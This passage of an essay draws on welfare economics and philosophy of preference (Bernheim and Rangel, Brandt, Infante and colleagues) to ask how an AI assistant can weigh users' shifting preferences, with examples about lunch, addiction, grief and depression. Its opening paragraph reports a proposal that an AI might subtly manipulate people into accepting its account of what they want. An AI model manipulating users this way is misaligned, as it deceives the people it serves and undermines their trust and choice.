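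He also expects people to reject an AI's account of what they really want simply because it comes from an AI, so he suggests involving them in constructing it. More worryingly, he suggests that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting the result if its designers were confident that it was safe. A commenter pointed out that people who discovered the manipulation would probably trust the AI less.

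### Rankings that no state contradicts

In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a rule that doesn't favour any state of mind. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The ranking must hold under all "ancillary conditions", their term for anything that may affect a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare, such as where a cafeteria displays the cake.

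Suppose Ana's assistant is ordering tomorrow's lunch and treats how hungry she is when she answers as an ancillary condition. The options are a salad, a burger and a stale sandwich, which she likes least whether or not she is hungry.

| Options | Her choice after eating | Her choice when hungry | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or burger | Salad | Burger | None |
| Salad or sandwich | Salad | Salad | Salad first |
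| Burger or sandwich | Burger | Burger | Burger first |

The assistant can rule out the sandwich but has no basis for choosing between the other two meals. It must also ignore Ana's slips. After eating, she picks the burger in 38% of her answers, so if the assistant applied the rule to every answer, it couldn't rank the two meals even in that state. The table therefore uses the meal with the higher reward in each state.

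The rule's rankings never form a circle, as long as the person must choose something from any set of options. If salad ranked above burger, burger above soup and soup above salad, Ana couldn't choose any of the three when all were available. Under fairly weak assumptions, no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

The more a person's judgements vary with their state of mind, the more cases the rule leaves undecided. In the Zaragoza auction, people bid €1.00 for the after-lunch cheese when full and €1.15 when hungry. If these averages were one person's values, an assistant could safely buy at 90 cents and refuse at €1.30, and would be unsure only between €1.00 and €1.15. If one person valued an extra dose at $35 after a regular dose and $60 while craving, as the heroin users did, the rule would give no answer at $50.

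Each new state can remove rankings but never add any, so a long record of Ana's moods could leave almost nothing ranked. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule can't rank everything and suggest refining it, for example by discarding "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their attention, their reasoning or their ability to do what they intend. If hunger keeps Ana from noticing the Nutri-Score, the answers she gives when hungry might count as suspect, and without them the salad would rank first. But discarding them requires deciding that a person who looks mainly at the food is impaired.

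Bernheim later defined a mistake more narrowly. As Fumagalli explains, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options despite having the relevant information, and would have chosen differently had they understood them. A hungry Ana who knows exactly what is in the burger hasn't made a mistake in this sense, though she may have if she orders it because she wrongly expects to be hungry tomorrow.

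Even without these refinements, the rule is useful when some options are bad in every state, or when a wrong decision would be hard to undo. The assistant can also use it to judge when to ask Ana instead of choosing for her. It is least useful when the assistant can't reach her and must order lunch to arrive by one o'clock.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists assume that people have consistent preferences hidden by errors, and that an analyst can recover these preferences by removing the errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They add that nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences should be consistent.

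They test the idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. But no calculation shows how to weigh enjoyment against health, so his reasoning may not settle which to choose. He also feels drawn to whichever option is more prominent, and acting on that feeling breaks no principle of sound reasoning. Removing every error from Joe's thinking may therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

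Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity, where everyone agrees that price is the standard. They see no such standard for the snacks in Amsterdam. They agree that the time of day is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week, but rejecting that reason doesn't establish whether to choose the apple or the chocolate bar.

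Fumagalli replies that we can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without imagining an inner agent. People also tend to revise circular choices when they notice them, which suggests that they accept consistency as a standard. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by judging rationality by how preferences fit together, not how people reason. These replies answer the charge that purification needs an inner agent, but not the point about the snacks, because Ana's preferences could be made consistent by following either state.

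Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have similar doubts but reach a different conclusion. They accept that an AI system could follow the preferences a person would have with better information, but this helps only when preferences change because the person has learned something. When preferences change for other reasons, the new ones may not be better informed. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It should admit that it is unsure what the person wants, put the person's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and help with hard choices without claiming to know which option is best.

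This approach fits better with how people treat each other. A good human assistant can order Ana's lunch without first deciding which of her states of mind reflects the real Ana. But "good assistant" may only be a new name for the same problem, since somebody must still decide when her values outweigh her request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that society should negotiate these standards, and that developers already train chatbots this way when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless. That describes the training fairly, but it means the training still depends on raters' judgements, which may also change when the raters are hungry or tired.

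### Hunger at lunchtime and a craving for heroin

Suppose Ana is hungry at noon and asks for a burger straight away. Her desire will disappear once she has eaten, but that is no reason to ignore it. We give thirsty people water even though they will stop wanting it after a glass or two. A calm advisor who knew Ana was hungry could take that into account and recommend the burger without being hungry too. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also allow this if the analyst treats eating a burger when hungry as a different option from eating one when full.

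If Ana is hungry at noon and asks for a burger next Tuesday, when she will have had a late breakfast, the advisor would discount her present hunger. Meta-preferences would settle the matter only if she had a strong and steady wish about her diet. A good assistant could avoid the problem by asking her again after lunch, since Tuesday's order isn't due yet.

Suppose Marek, who is in treatment for heroin addiction, has asked his assistant to block his dealer's number. During a craving, he asks it to unblock the number. He already knows the risks, so more information may not help. In 1979, Brandt proposed a test for such desires. Someone confronts the person with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time, without using rewards, moral language or relaxation techniques. Brandt counted desires that would survive this as rational and all others as irrational.

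In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett objects that an alcoholic may keep drinking after losing his job, family and friends, fully aware of what drink has done to him. His desire to drink is rational by Brandt's test. Brandt accepted this consequence, saying that people may have learned some desires too early and too firmly for facts to remove them. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, and the example suggests that a desire can persist when someone knows all the facts and still be a bad guide.

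Meta-preferences work better here. If Marek has wanted to be free of heroin for years, including during some of his cravings, his assistant has a good reason to keep the number blocked. Infante and colleagues think it may be reasonable to describe a person who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a "cold" mode that plans and a "hot" mode that reacts, although they doubt that the description extends to everyday choices.

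But some of what Marek says during a craving deserves attention. Withdrawal hurts, and his wish for relief is a good reason to call his clinic. He may even judge how much help he will need less accurately when he is calm. The heroin users who had just taken their regular dose seem to have undervalued an extra dose by about half. If Marek plans his treatment only when he feels well, he may arrange too little support for the days when he doesn't.

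### Grief and depression

Ines's brother died two weeks ago. She asks her assistant to cancel a work trip so that she can stay with her parents, and to delete all of her brother's messages. In a month she might choose differently about both.

According to Norlin, Rosati counts freedom from emotional distress among the ordinary good conditions for judgement. Applied strictly, this condition would disqualify everything Ines says at the moment. But her distress is a response to something that really happened, and it may help her see how much her parents need her. A calm advisor would see this only by imagining the loss vividly, as Firth's observer can. Ines may also want to go on grieving. If so, a system that treated her grief as an error to remove would go against her meta-preferences as well as her request.

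Deleting the messages is different because Ines couldn't get them back. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives poor protection here. If the assistant has asked her about the messages only since the death, it has no conflicting answer from another state of mind, so the rule would support deleting them. A good assistant would cancel the trip but offer to hide the messages for a few months. If she still wanted them deleted after that, it could delete them. The reason for waiting is that she should get the chance to judge again, even if her later judgement is no wiser.

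Jonas has been depressed for a year. He asks his assistant to decline every invitation because he believes his friends invite him out of pity. He gives the same answer each week, so his preference is reliable by every test of consistency, and asking again or averaging over many sessions would only confirm it. He hasn't recently been in a state of mind in which he judged otherwise, and he may not want to feel differently, because he thinks he doesn't deserve company.

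Jonas's judgement may still rest on a false belief. If he thinks his friends don't miss him and they do, an informed advisor would want him to know this, and Armstrong's procedure would remove or qualify a preference that depended on the error. But learning the facts may not change how he feels. He may also have a different reason, such as no longer enjoying evenings out, which could be true while he is depressed. Better information about his friends could not then correct his judgement.

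The assistant also shouldn't dismiss Jonas's wishes because he is depressed. He may be right that a loud party would exhaust him. A good assistant could decline the party, leave a close friend's invitation open, tell him why it doubts that his friends are acting out of pity, and encourage him to talk to a doctor. If he still says no to the friend, the assistant has to decide whether to send the refusal. It can't learn from Jonas's answers how much weight to give that refusal, however often it asks.
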